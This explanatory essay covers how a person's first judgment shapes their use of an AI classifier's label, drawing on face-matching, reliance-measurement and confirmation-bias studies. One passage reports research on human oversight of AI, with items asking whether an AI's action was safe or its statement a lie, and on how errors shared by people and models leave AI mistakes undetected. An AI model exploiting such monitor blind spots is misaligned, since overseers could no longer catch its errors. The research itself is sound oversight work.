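# How a person's own judgment affects the way they process an AI classifier's label on the same item

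## Judging first, then seeing the label: the procedure and what a label is worth as evidence

An examiner at a passport office compares two photographs and records whether they show the same person. The examiner then sees a facial recognition system's answer for the same pair, "same" or "different", and makes a final decision. Many procedures meant to keep a human in charge of automated decisions work this way. A person judges an item, sees the label given by a classifier (a program that assigns each item to a category), and then has the last word. The same procedure can be used for medical scans or suspected fake images. In each case, it raises the questions of how a person's own answer affects their reading of the classifier's, and how much their judgment contributes to the result.

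Face matching is a good way to study these questions because every pair has a definite right answer and people find the task hard. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average observer gets 10–30% of unfamiliar pairs wrong, depending on the test. Good algorithms do better. Organisations still keep people in the procedure. Howard and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*: a person can recognise when automated matching is not appropriate, and someone has to take over when the technology fails.

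Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran the examiner's sequence with 129 members of the public. Participants saw a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, they answered on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw their answer beside that of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again without another look at the faces. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and participants knew that figure from the instructions. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% before they saw the system's answer to 78.9% afterwards.

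In each round of a judge-first procedure, the person studies an item, records a first judgment, and then sees the label, which is the category the classifier assigns to the item. A label that agrees with the first judgment is a match, and one that disagrees is a mismatch. (Face researchers also use "match" for two photographs of the same person, but here it refers only to agreement between the label and the first judgment.) The person then gives a final judgment, which is the answer that stands, and goes on to the next item, often without learning the correct answer. In a label-first procedure, the person sees the label before or while judging, so there is no first judgment made without it.

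### Four outcomes of a mismatch

When the person and the classifier disagree on a two-way question, exactly one of them is right, and the person has to choose which answer to give. If the photographs do show the same person, four things can happen.

| First judgment | Label | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "different" (wrong) | "same" (right) | "same" | appropriate acceptance |
| "different" (wrong) | "same" (right) | "different" | underreliance |
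| "same" (right) | "different" (wrong) | "same" | appropriate rejection |
| "same" (right) | "different" (wrong) | "different" | overreliance |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong label, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell right advice from wrong and to act accordingly. Someone who accepts every label never underrelies, but hasn't shown any ability to tell good labels from bad ones. The same is true of someone who avoids overreliance by rejecting every label.

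Researchers disagree about how to treat cases where a person's initial answer matches the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ, and leaves it undefined when they agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the same approach, because a person who already held the label's answer may have given the label no weight. A simpler measure of this kind is the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. The switch fraction does not separate good switches from bad ones.

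In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) sorted responses differently, by whether the person agreed with the AI and whether the AI was right. They counted every agreement with a wrong prediction as "overtrust", regardless of how the person came to agree.

The choice of definition can change a result by a factor of three. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge faces first and showed them the label from a 92.5% accurate algorithm only when it disagreed with their judgment. Participants switched to a wrong label in 0.9% of all decisions. In a further 1.92%, their first judgment matched the algorithm's wrong answer, so they saw no label and did not reconsider. Overreliance is 0.9% on the narrow definition, while "overtrust" in the sense of Liu and colleagues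 is 2.82% because it includes these shared errors. It is better to count shared errors separately, because they have a different cause and remedy. Being more sceptical of labels would not help a person who already agreed with the label.

### Discrimination and criterion

A percentage of correct answers also combines two aspects of a person's performance. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions about uncertain evidence, separates them. In this theory, each pair of faces gives the examiner an impression of similarity. The impression is stronger on average when both photographs show the same person, but impressions from the two kinds of pair overlap considerably. The examiner answers "same" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. Discrimination is how well the impressions separate the two kinds of pair. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, which determines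 how readily the examiner answers "same".

Suppose one examiner answers "same" to 85% of pairs that show one person and to 15% of pairs that show two, while a second answers "same" to 95% and 33%. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A hit is answering "same" when the pair shows one person, a false alarm is answering "same" when it shows two, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Both examiners have a d′ of about 2.1, so they discriminate equally well, but the second has a laxer criterion for "same". If half the applicants are impostors, the first examiner is right 85% of the time and the second 81%. If only one in ten is an impostor, the second examiner's accuracy rises to 92%, although the second still lets through more than twice as many impostors as the first.

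A label can add information, which improves discrimination, or it can merely shift people towards one answer. Hua and colleagues measured discrimination across all possible cut-offs with the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and found that it rose with the label, as accuracy did. Mueller and colleagues (2024) found a shift towards one answer in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, where only 10% of the pairs showed two different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the algorithm's similarity score or only its "same" or "different" verdict, but they leaned further towards "same" when they saw only the verdict.

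### What a label should be worth

Two probabilities give a first benchmark for how much an examiner should make of a match or mismatch between their own judgment and the label. For a question with two possible answers, let h be the probability that the examiner's first judgment is right and a the probability that the label is right. Assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that learning the examiner is wrong about an item does not change the chance that the classifier is wrong about it too.

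A match can come about in two ways. Both are right, with probability ha, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − h)(1 − a). The share of matches that are right is therefore

P(both right | match) = ha / (ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)).

A mismatch also has two sources. Either the person is wrong and the label right, with probability (1 − h)a, or the person is right and the label wrong, with probability h(1 − a). So

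P(label right | mismatch) = (1 − h)a / ((1 − h)a + h(1 − a)).

In another example, a person and a classifier judge the same 10,000 cases, and the person is right 85% of the time and the classifier 95%. Both are right in 8,075 cases and both are wrong in 75, so the label matches the person's judgment in 8,150 cases, and 99.1% of these matches are correct. In the 1,850 mismatches, the label is right 1,425 times (77%) and the person 425 times.

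The same calculation is simpler in odds. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, and a person who is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1. When their answers match, multiplying the odds gives about 108 to 1 in favour of the shared answer. When they differ, dividing the classifier's odds by the person's leaves about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the label. But if an examiner is right 98% of the time when feeling certain, the odds behind a certain answer are 49 to 1, and that answer should stand against the label. The label's reliability should therefore be compared with the person's reliability on answers held with the same degree of confidence as the current one. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) builds a fuller statistical model on this principle, combining human and machine classifications and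 allowing for the different ways in which each expresses confidence.

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, first judgments that participants marked "definitely" were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system. On average, no level of confidence justified overruling the label. A participant who adopted it every time would have scored 92.3% instead of the 78.9% that people reached. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that always following a more accurate AI is a simple way to improve on unaided human performance, which raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

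Always following the label gets 9,500 of the 10,000 items right. The person's first judgment differs from the label on 425 of the classifier's 500 errors, but also on 1,425 items that the classifier labeled correctly. A person who could tell which of these mismatches were the classifier's mistakes would get 9,925 items right.

Averages can be badly misleading here, though. Suppose the 10,000 cases are travellers at a border, only 100 of whom are impostors, and that the examiner and the classifier are each as accurate on impostors as on everyone else. In 1,415 cases the examiner answers "different" and the label is "same", and the label is right in 99.7% of them. In 435 cases the examiner answers "same" and the label is "different", and the label is right in 14 of them, or 3.3%. The label is still right in 77% of all mismatches, but that figure describes neither group. An examiner who knows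 how rare impostors are has good reason to believe their own "same" over the label's "different". They also have good reason to look again, since those 435 cases contain 14 of the 15 impostors they missed. What to do about a mismatch depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as on which answer is more likely to be right.

### When the person and the classifier make the same mistakes

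Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is usually false. For example, with accuracies still at 85% and 95%, the person and the classifier could share 300 errors instead of 75.

| Of 10,000 cases | Independent errors | 300 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,075 | 8,300 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 300 |
| Label right, person wrong | 1,425 | 1,200 |
| Person right, label wrong | 425 | 200 |
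| Share of matches that are right | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Share of mismatches in which the label is right | 77% | 86% |

Neither the person nor the classifier has become less accurate, but when they agree, they are now wrong 3.5% of the time instead of 0.9%. Agreement is evidence to the extent that the classifier could have disagreed. If the classifier tends to get the same items wrong as the person, it will often fail to contradict a wrong first judgment, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the judgment is right.

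*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives the general algebra. It defines excess joint error as the share of items that both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, that is 3% minus 0.75%, or 2.25%. With both accuracies fixed, each kind of mismatch shrinks by this amount, or 225 cases in 10,000. Cases in which only the person is right fall from 425 to 200, and cases in which only the label is right fall from 1,425 to 1,200. The label is therefore right in about 86% of mismatches, up from 77%. If the person were the more accurate of the two, the label would instead be right in a smaller share of mismatches than before. The excess joint error weakens oversight in two ways. The person's first judgment exposes only 200 of the classifier's 500 errors, or 40%, down from 85%, and the best score possible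 from choosing between the two answers falls from 9,925 to 9,700. If the person shared all of the classifier's errors, they would never be right in a mismatch and could correct nothing.

A person's errors and a classifier's errors can be correlated without any contact between the two, simply because some items are hard for both. Imagine that 7,500 of the 10,000 pairs are so easy that both always get them right. The other 2,500 are blurred photographs and look-alikes, on which the person is right 40% of the time and the classifier 80%, independently of each other. Overall accuracy is again 85% for the person and 95% for the classifier, and they share 300 errors. When they agree on an easy pair, they are always right, but when they agree on a hard pair, they are right only 73% of the time. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence on the hard pairs, where an examiner most wants reassurance.

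Overlapping information has a similar effect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI that draw on a common pool of sources, and measure overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. The AI's value to an assisted decision is its marginal value, the improvement it makes possible beyond the person's own information. This can be close to zero even when the AI is very accurate alone. Their example of what they call correlation neglect is a physician who counts key test results twice because they do not realise that a recommendation already incorporates them. In the table above, a person making this mistake would take a match to be 99.1% safe when it is 96.5% safe. In their model, if the overlap is large enough, a person who neglects the correlation can end up worse off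 with a weak AI than with none.

The measured errors of people and classifiers overlap, by amounts that vary with the task. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people's first judgments were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the algorithm got right and on 25.6% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong in 1.92% of cases, compared with about 0.9% if their errors had been independent. People and the algorithm were both usually right, and the correlation between their errors was modest, but it roughly doubled the number of errors that a disagreement between them could not reveal.

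Shi and colleagues found a stronger correlation between human and model errors on harder material. They collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI's planned action was safe or its statement a lie. Groups of three unassisted raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. (Some tasks allowed more than two answers, so both could be wrong in different ways, and 22% is an upper limit on how often they made the same error.) On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation between people and Sonnet was 0.41, compared with about 0.29 in the 300-error example. Between Sonnet and a second model, Gemini, it was 0.60. A human opinion therefore still added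 information that another model's opinion would not have.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports positively correlated errors between people and language models. The correlation was strong on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and weaker on a collection of social science studies. Prompting the model to anticipate human mistakes, argue against the human's reasoning or attend to different information did not reliably remove the correlation.

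A statistical model can allow for all this if it has the data. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* includes a parameter for the correlation between human and machine judgments and estimates it from cases with known answers. An individual examiner has no such estimate, and an organisation can get one only if it keeps the judgments that examiners made before seeing the label. The correlation may also depend on the procedure. In the study by Shi and colleagues, on items that Sonnet got wrong, groups of raters were right 36.7% of the time unassisted and 20.6% of the time when they chose from candidate answers supplied by the model. This drop is what one would expect if the model's answers had influenced the raters. It may also partly reflect differences between the raters in each condition, because the researchers could not establish that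 they had assigned them at random.

### A label that depends only on the person

In the extreme case, all the information in the label comes from the person's first judgment. Experimenters sometimes program the label to match that judgment at a fixed rate so that they can control how often the label agrees or disagrees with the person, as in an EEG (scalp-recorded brain activity) study of responses to matching and conflicting labels. The label looks like a classifier's output, but no classifier has examined the item.

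Call the programmed match rate m, and let it be the same whether the person is right or wrong. The first judgment is right and the label matches it with probability hm. The first judgment is wrong and the label matches it with probability (1 − h)m. Hence

P(first judgment right | match) = hm / (hm + (1 − h)m) = h.

The m cancels, leaving h. For a mismatch, 1 − m replaces m and also cancels, so the answer is again h. The person's confidence should therefore stay the same whichever label appears.

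With h at 85% and a match rate of 80%, 10,000 cases produce 8,000 matches, of which 6,800 are right, and 2,000 mismatches, in which the first judgment is right 1,700 times, so the first judgment is right 85% of the time in both groups. The label is right in 7,100 cases, or 71%, because it copies a fairly accurate person most of the time. Someone who saw the labels without having judged the items could therefore learn from them, but the person who made the first judgments cannot. A participant who applied the formula for independent errors to the 71% figure would expect the label to be right in 30% of mismatches, but it is right in only 15%. Switching after a mismatch lowers that participant's accuracy on average, even though it may seem reasonable to someone who believes that a real classifier produced the label.

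## How committing to an answer changes the weighing of later evidence

In the calculations above, a label had the same value whether or not the person had already answered, but people may not treat it that way. After choosing between two answers, people tend to weigh later evidence differently, even when they have no cherished belief to defend, as when averaging numbers or judging which way dots are moving. Five studies measured this, but none showed participants a classifier's label. The later evidence was more numbers, more dots, a memory of the same lines, or a bet that participants attributed to a partner, so any conclusion about labels is an extrapolation.

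### Less weight on everything that follows

In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015) had 21 participants each complete 300 trials of a number-averaging task. Participants saw eight two-digit numbers, each for half a second, and on three-quarters of the trials they then reported whether the mean was above or below 50. When eight more numbers followed, they estimated the mean of all 16. The two sets had independent means, so an accurate estimate had to weight them equally.

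Choosing "above" or "below" halfway through made people's estimates worse, and the later numbers moved those estimates less than when people had not chosen. In another experiment, with visual evidence, a choice made people less likely to revise their decision. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, replicated the reduced sensitivity to later numbers and also found it with moving dots. In the dot task, participants also clicked the mouse on trials without a choice, so the hand movement alone cannot explain the difference.

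If the effect carries over to labels, an examiner who has recorded "same" will respond less to any label, whether or not it agrees with that answer, than one who has studied the photographs for just as long without answering.

### Three ways a choice can bias the next judgment

A general loss of sensitivity is only one possibility. A person could also favour evidence that supports their choice, or simply begin the next step with a lean towards it. These come apart when written as formulas. Let e₁ be the evidence before the choice and e₂ the evidence after it, with evidence for the chosen answer counted as positive and evidence against it as negative. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the gains, meaning how far each piece of evidence moves the final estimate y. Someone who made no choice would arrive at

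y = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂.

With lower gain on all later evidence, a factor g between 0 and 1 shrinks the second term:

y = w₁e₁ + g·w₂e₂.

With selective gain, the weight depends on which side the new evidence supports:

y = w₁e₁ + w₊e₂ if e₂ supports the choice, and w₁e₁ + w₋e₂ if it opposes it, where w₊ is larger than w₋.

In the purest version only w₊ rises and w₋ stays at its old value. With a shifted starting point, the choice adds a constant k and leaves the weights alone:

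y = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + k.

Suppose the early evidence is 10 degrees towards the chosen side and both weights start at one half. The table gives the estimates for different values of the later evidence.

| Later evidence | No choice | Lower gain on all (g = 0.8) | Selective gain (0.6 for, 0.4 against) | Shifted start (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for | 15 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 for | 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
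| 10 against | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 against | −5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Gap between 10 and 20 for | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gap between 10 and 20 against | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With strong evidence, selective gain and a shifted start give the same estimates, 17 and −3, so an experimenter can't distinguish them just by finding that people end up closer to their choice. The experimenter also has to look at the gaps between estimates. A shift moves every estimate by the same amount, so people still tell 10 degrees from 20 as well as they would have without a choice. Selective gain makes them better at this on the chosen side than on the other. A general loss of gain makes them worse at it on both sides, and detecting that loss requires a comparison with trials on which nobody chose.

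Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, studied this difference in an experiment. Participants watched a cloud of dots drift for three-quarters of a second in a direction up to 20 degrees to either side of a reference line, and reported whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of that line. Two seconds after the cloud stopped, a second cloud appeared, moving in an independently chosen direction. Participants then rotated a line to show the average direction of both clouds.

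Participants gave later clouds more weight in their estimates when those clouds agreed with their choice than when they disagreed. Early clouds showed no such difference. Participants' estimates also distinguished 10 degrees from 20 degrees better on the chosen side, as selective gain predicts. In simulations, a shifted start could account well for the overall estimates but not for this difference in sensitivity. Some participants also showed signs of a shift as well as the change in gain, so the mechanisms can operate together.

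A similar pattern could arise even if the choice itself changed nothing. Someone who happens to see motion as more clockwise than it is on a given trial will choose "clockwise" and may then misjudge the next cloud in the same direction. Talluri and colleagues' model of this shared noise fitted worse than selective gain for nine of ten participants and could not produce the difference in sensitivity. The effect also followed people's answers more closely than the dots' actual motion, which points to the choice as its source.

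Ten participants is a small sample, even though each completed eleven sessions of the main task. Sixteen people started, two did not finish, and the researchers excluded four whose estimates barely tracked the motion. The best support for the result is that Talluri and colleagues found the same preference for evidence that agreed with the choice when they reanalysed the number-averaging data from the 21 people in the experiment by Bronfman and colleagues.

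The same data show both a general loss of sensitivity to later evidence and a selective preference for evidence that supports the choice, and the two are compatible. Suppose later evidence has a weight of 0.5 when people make no choice. If making a choice lowers that weight to 0.45 for supporting evidence and 0.35 for opposing evidence, people have become both less sensitive overall and biased. Talluri and colleagues found that supporting evidence had more weight than the *early* evidence, but they excluded trials without a choice from that analysis. It therefore doesn't settle whether making a choice increases sensitivity to supporting evidence or only protects it from the general loss.

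Later work suggests that the bias arises when people use the evidence, not when they take it in. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* analyzed recordings of brain activity and found no sign that a choice changed how precisely sensory cortex encoded later evidence. The choice instead changed how the encoded evidence influenced the next judgment, with the posterior parietal cortex as an important stage. A person who dismisses a label that contradicts their judgment may therefore still have registered it accurately.

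To test the three mechanisms with labels, the classifier would have to report graded confidence, say 60% or 90%, because a plain "same" or "different" has only one strength. Some participants would also have to study the items without answering first. Researchers could then compare how much further a 90% label moves people than a 60% label. If a first judgment shrinks that difference whether or not the label agrees with it, people have lost gain, or sensitivity to the strength of evidence, in general. If the difference is larger for labels that match the first judgment than for labels that contradict it, the gain is selective. If the difference stays the same but final answers all lean towards the first judgment, the starting point has shifted. The comparison should use log odds, since confidence that is already near 100% has little room to rise.

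### What confidence adds

Response times offer another way to separate a shifted start from a change in gain. In a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way decisions, a running total of evidence starts at a point z and moves towards one of two bounds, each of which triggers an answer. After time t the total is

x(t) = z + vt + noise,

where the drift rate v is how fast the evidence pushes it. A head start at z matters most for quick answers. A bias in v keeps accumulating and affects slow answers too.

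*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) used this model to study how confidence in an answer affects the weighing of later evidence. Participants judged whether dots were moving left or right and rated their confidence. They then saw more dots, always with the same true direction as before, and answered again. The extra dots were therefore evidence for the correct answer, and gave anyone whose first answer was wrong a chance to correct it.

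Confidence and accuracy usually rise together. To raise confidence alone, the researchers increased the share of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15% and adjusted the share moving in the right direction to keep accuracy level. In the 28 participants of their first study, confidence rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points while accuracy stayed about the same. People whose confidence rose more tended to have a larger drop in changes of mind (r = −0.69), and this correlation appeared again in two further studies. The correlation is across people and the average boost in confidence was small, but it links confidence to changes of mind even when accuracy does not differ.

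For the second study, with 23 people, Rollwage and colleagues compared ten versions of the drift-diffusion model. In the best-fitting version, confidence moved the starting point towards the original answer, sped up the accumulation of evidence for that answer and slowed the accumulation of evidence against it. The effect on accumulation was stronger than the effect on the starting point. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019) also found evidence of an effect on accumulation in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, which challenged the common assumption that earlier choices influence later trials by shifting the starting point.

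The third study used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record magnetic fields from the brains of 25 people. The researchers trained a program to use brain activity during the first set of dots to predict whether a person would answer left or right. They then ran the program on brain activity during the second set. Its output should drift towards the true direction as the person takes in the new evidence. After a confident answer, the output drifted readily when the new dots supported the answer and hardly at all when they contradicted it. This difference was smaller after less confident answers.

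This design has a weakness that the experiment by Talluri and colleagues does not share. Because both sets of dots always moved the same way, the new evidence contradicted the first answer only when that answer was wrong. Someone whose attention lapsed for a few seconds could answer wrongly and then take in little from the second set, without being biased towards their first answer. Lapses do not obviously explain why confidence made the contrast larger, but the near-total loss of contradicting evidence is probably the least secure part of the finding.

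Confidence also affects which evidence people seek. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants who could choose what to look at sampled more from the option they had already picked, and more still when they were confident. As a result, they tended to stick with their first choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. This seems inconsistent with the studies by Talluri and Rollwage, which found biases even though participants had no say in what they saw. But the result matters for an examiner who can reopen the two photographs after a mismatch, because looking again will help less if the examiner mostly looks for features that support the first answer.

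### Treating a fallible answer as settled

Unlike the studies so far, Luu and Stocker's (2018) *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* gave participants nothing new to look at after their choice. Participants saw an array of short lines, reported whether its overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary, and then reproduced the tilt with a joystick, with only their memory of the array and their own answer to guide them.

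Their estimates lay too far from the boundary, on the side they had chosen. The bias was largest when the lines were noisy and the true tilt was close to the boundary, where the answer was most likely to be wrong. Luu and Stocker explain it with a model in which people treat their answer as a fact. After answering "clockwise", a person weighs the possible tilts θ given the remembered evidence m by the rule

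p(θ | m, "clockwise") ∝ p(m | θ) p(θ) if θ is clockwise, and 0 if it is not.

If the true tilt is one degree clockwise, an unbiased observer would still give some probability to slight anticlockwise tilts, but a person who has answered "clockwise" no longer does. The average of the remaining tilts is further from the boundary, so the person's estimate is too.

In a later experiment, a cue before each array replaced the participants' own judgment. It showed whether the array would be clockwise or anticlockwise, and participants knew it was always correct. Their estimates showed nearly the same bias. Ruling out the other side is sensible when the cue is infallible, but in the comparable experiment without the cue, the same people did almost the same thing with their own fallible answers. Each experiment had only five participants, and one person took part in all three.

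Unlike the cue, a classifier's label can be wrong, and participants know it. Still, the result raises the possibility that in label-first procedures, a category supplied by someone else narrows what a person considers as much as one they reach themselves. People may also narrow what they consider when they are not asked for a first judgment. Luu and Stocker fitted their model to data from an earlier motion experiment in which participants estimated the direction but never reported a category. The estimates fell into two clusters, one on each side of the boundary, which suggests that participants had still categorised the motion.

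Luu and Stocker suggest that people treat their answer as settled because the memory of a tilt grows noisier with each second. According to their model, people who estimated from memory alone would contradict the answer they had just given on a large share of trials near the boundary. Answers and estimates actually conflicted on about 4% of trials, and slips of the finger and unsteady joystick movements can account for those. Treating the answer as settled keeps a person consistent, but it also locks in the error when the answer was wrong. The title of a 2021 follow-up paper, *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory*, states that the stored impression survives the judgment. The brain recordings suggest the same for new evidence.

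### When the later evidence is someone else's opinion

Of the five studies, *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength* (Kappes, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) has the setup most like seeing a classifier's label. Pairs of participants judged whether 175 properties were on sale for more or less than a stated price, and each bet between 1 and 60 cents on every answer. Later, inside a brain scanner, they again saw their own answer and bet, then saw their partner's, and placed a final bet. The partner's bet measured how sure the partner was, much like a confidence score beside a label.

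The 31 participants raised their bets by an average of 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed. That reduction was not reliably different from the change in their bets when the partner's answer was hidden. The partner's confidence mattered only when the two agreed. In those cases, a larger bet by the partner went with a larger final bet by the participant (a partial correlation of 0.26, controlling for the participant's initial bet). When they disagreed, the correlation was 0.05 and not reliably different from zero.

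This is the slope test for selective gain, using opinions instead of dots. The strength of a partner's opinion influenced participants when it supported their own answer, but hardly at all when it opposed it. Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so they had not ignored the ones that came with disagreement. When the partner agreed, activity in the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with monitoring errors, fell as the partner's confidence rose. Activity there did not reliably track the partner's confidence in an opposing answer, although another frontal region tracked confidence in both cases.

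An algorithm set the partner's answers to agree with the participant on half the trials, so they carried no information about the house prices, like the programmed labels at the end of the previous section. Participants believed the answers came from the person they had met, so the study shows how people respond to a human's opinion, not a machine's. The betting method may also have hidden some of the influence of strong disagreement, because participants could only bet more or less on their original answer. Someone the partner had thoroughly convinced could only cut the bet to the minimum.

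A partner's judgment can evidently bias how people interpret later evidence, but their own earlier judgment seems to bias it more. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* fitted drift-diffusion models to a visual task that people did in pairs. The estimated effect on drift rate was about three times as large for a person's own judgment as for the partner's (0.96 versus 0.33 in one experiment and 1.36 versus 0.45 in another). Both kinds of judgment also tended to shift the starting point.

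### When keeping an answer is rational

Holding on to an answer can still be reasonable. Rollwage and colleagues note that a shifted starting point may be what good reasoning requires, because a confident answer usually rests on more evidence, and that evidence should still count when new evidence arrives. In the previous section's odds comparison, the first judgment is that starting point, and it should stand after a mismatch if its odds, honestly estimated, exceed the label's. Selective gain is different because it changes how much weight the label gets depending on whether it agrees with the first judgment.

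If the examiner from the previous section holds an answer with a warranted 98% confidence, and a label that is right 95% of the time contradicts it, the examiner should keep the answer but lower their confidence to 72%. If the examiner gives opposing labels only half their proper weight on the log-odds scale, the label's odds shrink from 19:1 to about 4.4:1. The examiner still keeps the answer, but their confidence falls only to 92%. For an examiner who starts out 85% sure, the same underweighting changes the answer. The odds should favor the label by 3.4:1, but at half weight they favor the examiner's own answer by 1.3:1, so the examiner keeps an answer that is probably wrong.

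So the same amount of bias can change one person's final answers but not another's. Even when the answer stays the same, the person's reduced doubt can matter, for instance if they are supposed to refer uncertain cases to a colleague.

All of this assumes that the person's confidence is warranted, which it may not be. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, about a quarter of "definitely" answers were wrong. Someone who treats such an answer as near-certain may weigh the label correctly and still wrongly keep the answer, because they started out too confident. Feedback about their own accuracy could correct that overconfidence, but it would not directly help a person who discounts unwelcome labels.

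A source that contradicts a good answer is probably not a good source, but this is a reason to discount its labels on later items, not the current one. Suppose an examiner who is 85% sure of an answer meets an unfamiliar classifier that is equally likely to be 95% accurate or to be guessing. Its average accuracy is 72.5%, which already allows for the chance that it is guessing, so the examiner should use that figure to weigh the first label, with no further discount if the label doesn't match their answer. After a mismatch, the probability that the classifier is the 95% accurate one drops from 50% to 27%, so the examiner should trust its next label less.

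A person who is fairly sure should usually lose more confidence from disagreement than they gain from agreement. In the earlier example of an examiner who is 85% accurate and a classifier that is 95% accurate, agreement should add about 14 percentage points to the examiner's confidence and disagreement should subtract about 62. Participants in the experiment by Kappes and colleagues instead moved their bets further after agreement. However, bets are not probabilities, and the participants' answers were right only 52% of the time, so they had little justified confidence to lose.

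Some researchers think the preference for supporting evidence may be more reasonable than it looks. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that even ideal Bayesian confidence responds more to evidence for the chosen answer when a person is considering many alternatives. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, attribute the bias to the approximations a brain has to make when it cannot do exact inference. These arguments apply less to an examiner with two possible answers and a label of known accuracy, because the exact calculation takes only one line.

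### Does stating a category change the next decision?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that putting a judgment into words changes the state of mind in which a person makes the next decision. On this view, asking people to categorise an item before they decide what to do about it changes what they decide, as well as how they weigh later evidence.

The usual test is the law of total probability. Suppose moderators look at images, call each one "fake" or "real", and then decide whether to remove it. The overall removal rate is

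P(remove) = P(fake) × P(remove | fake) + P(real) × P(remove | real),

where "fake" and "real" are the moderators' own categories. If they call 60% of images fake and remove 80% of those, and remove 10% of the 40% they call real, the total is 0.48 + 0.04, or 52%. Another group sees the same images and decides about removal without categorising. If categorising changes nothing, this group should also remove about 52%. Suppose it removes 60%. Advocates of the stronger claim call the gap of eight points an interference effect.

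Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, review several experiments that found such gaps. In some, participants categorised faces as good or bad and then decided whether to attack or withdraw. Their decisions usually followed the category, but they attacked at a different overall rate from people who decided without categorising. Gaps also appeared when a computer supplied the category, and in an online image-analysis experiment in which participants worked with an AI assistant. These last two are the only experiments in this section in which a machine supplied or supported the judgment. Humr and colleagues argue for the quantum account and do not give the size of the gaps, so their review is better evidence that the effect occurs than of how much it matters.

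The quantum account borrows the mathematics of quantum theory and makes no claim that the brain is a quantum system. Before anyone asks, the moderator's mind is in a superposition, a blend of "fake" and "real" that is not yet either. Asking for a category forces it into one of them. Without that step, the two routes to removal remain open together, and the rule for combining them has an extra term:

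P(remove) = 0.48 + 0.04 + 2√(0.48 × 0.04) cos φ.

The angle φ describes how the two routes combine. The last term can range from −0.28 to +0.28, and cos φ = 0.29 gives the observed 60%. But some value of φ would fit any removal rate from 24% to 80%, so a single gap cannot confirm the account. A better test would estimate φ from one set of conditions and use it to predict the gap in another.

Ordinary probability can explain the gap in several ways. The law of total probability relates quantities within one situation, and the two groups of moderators were in different ones. Studies of commitment suggest that saying "fake" makes a person more inclined to act on that judgment. If so, the 80% measured after moderators said "fake" is not the rate at which moderators who haven't stated a judgment remove images they privately think are fake. The gap would then measure the effect of commitment, and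 explaining it would not require superposition. Moderators who decide directly may also leave some images uncategorised, a third possibility that the formula omits. The extra question also gives people more time to think about the image.

A machine's label can also change a person's decisions by giving them new information. Suppose 60% of images are fake, and a moderator who cannot tell real from fake must remove any image that is more likely fake than not. Without a label, the moderator removes every image. With a label that is right 90% of the time, the moderator removes only the 58% that the classifier calls fake. The removal rate drops by 42 points even though the moderator reasons perfectly in both cases. Gaps found with an informative label are therefore weak evidence for interference. A cleaner experiment would use the person's own categories, or labels that participants know to be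 random.

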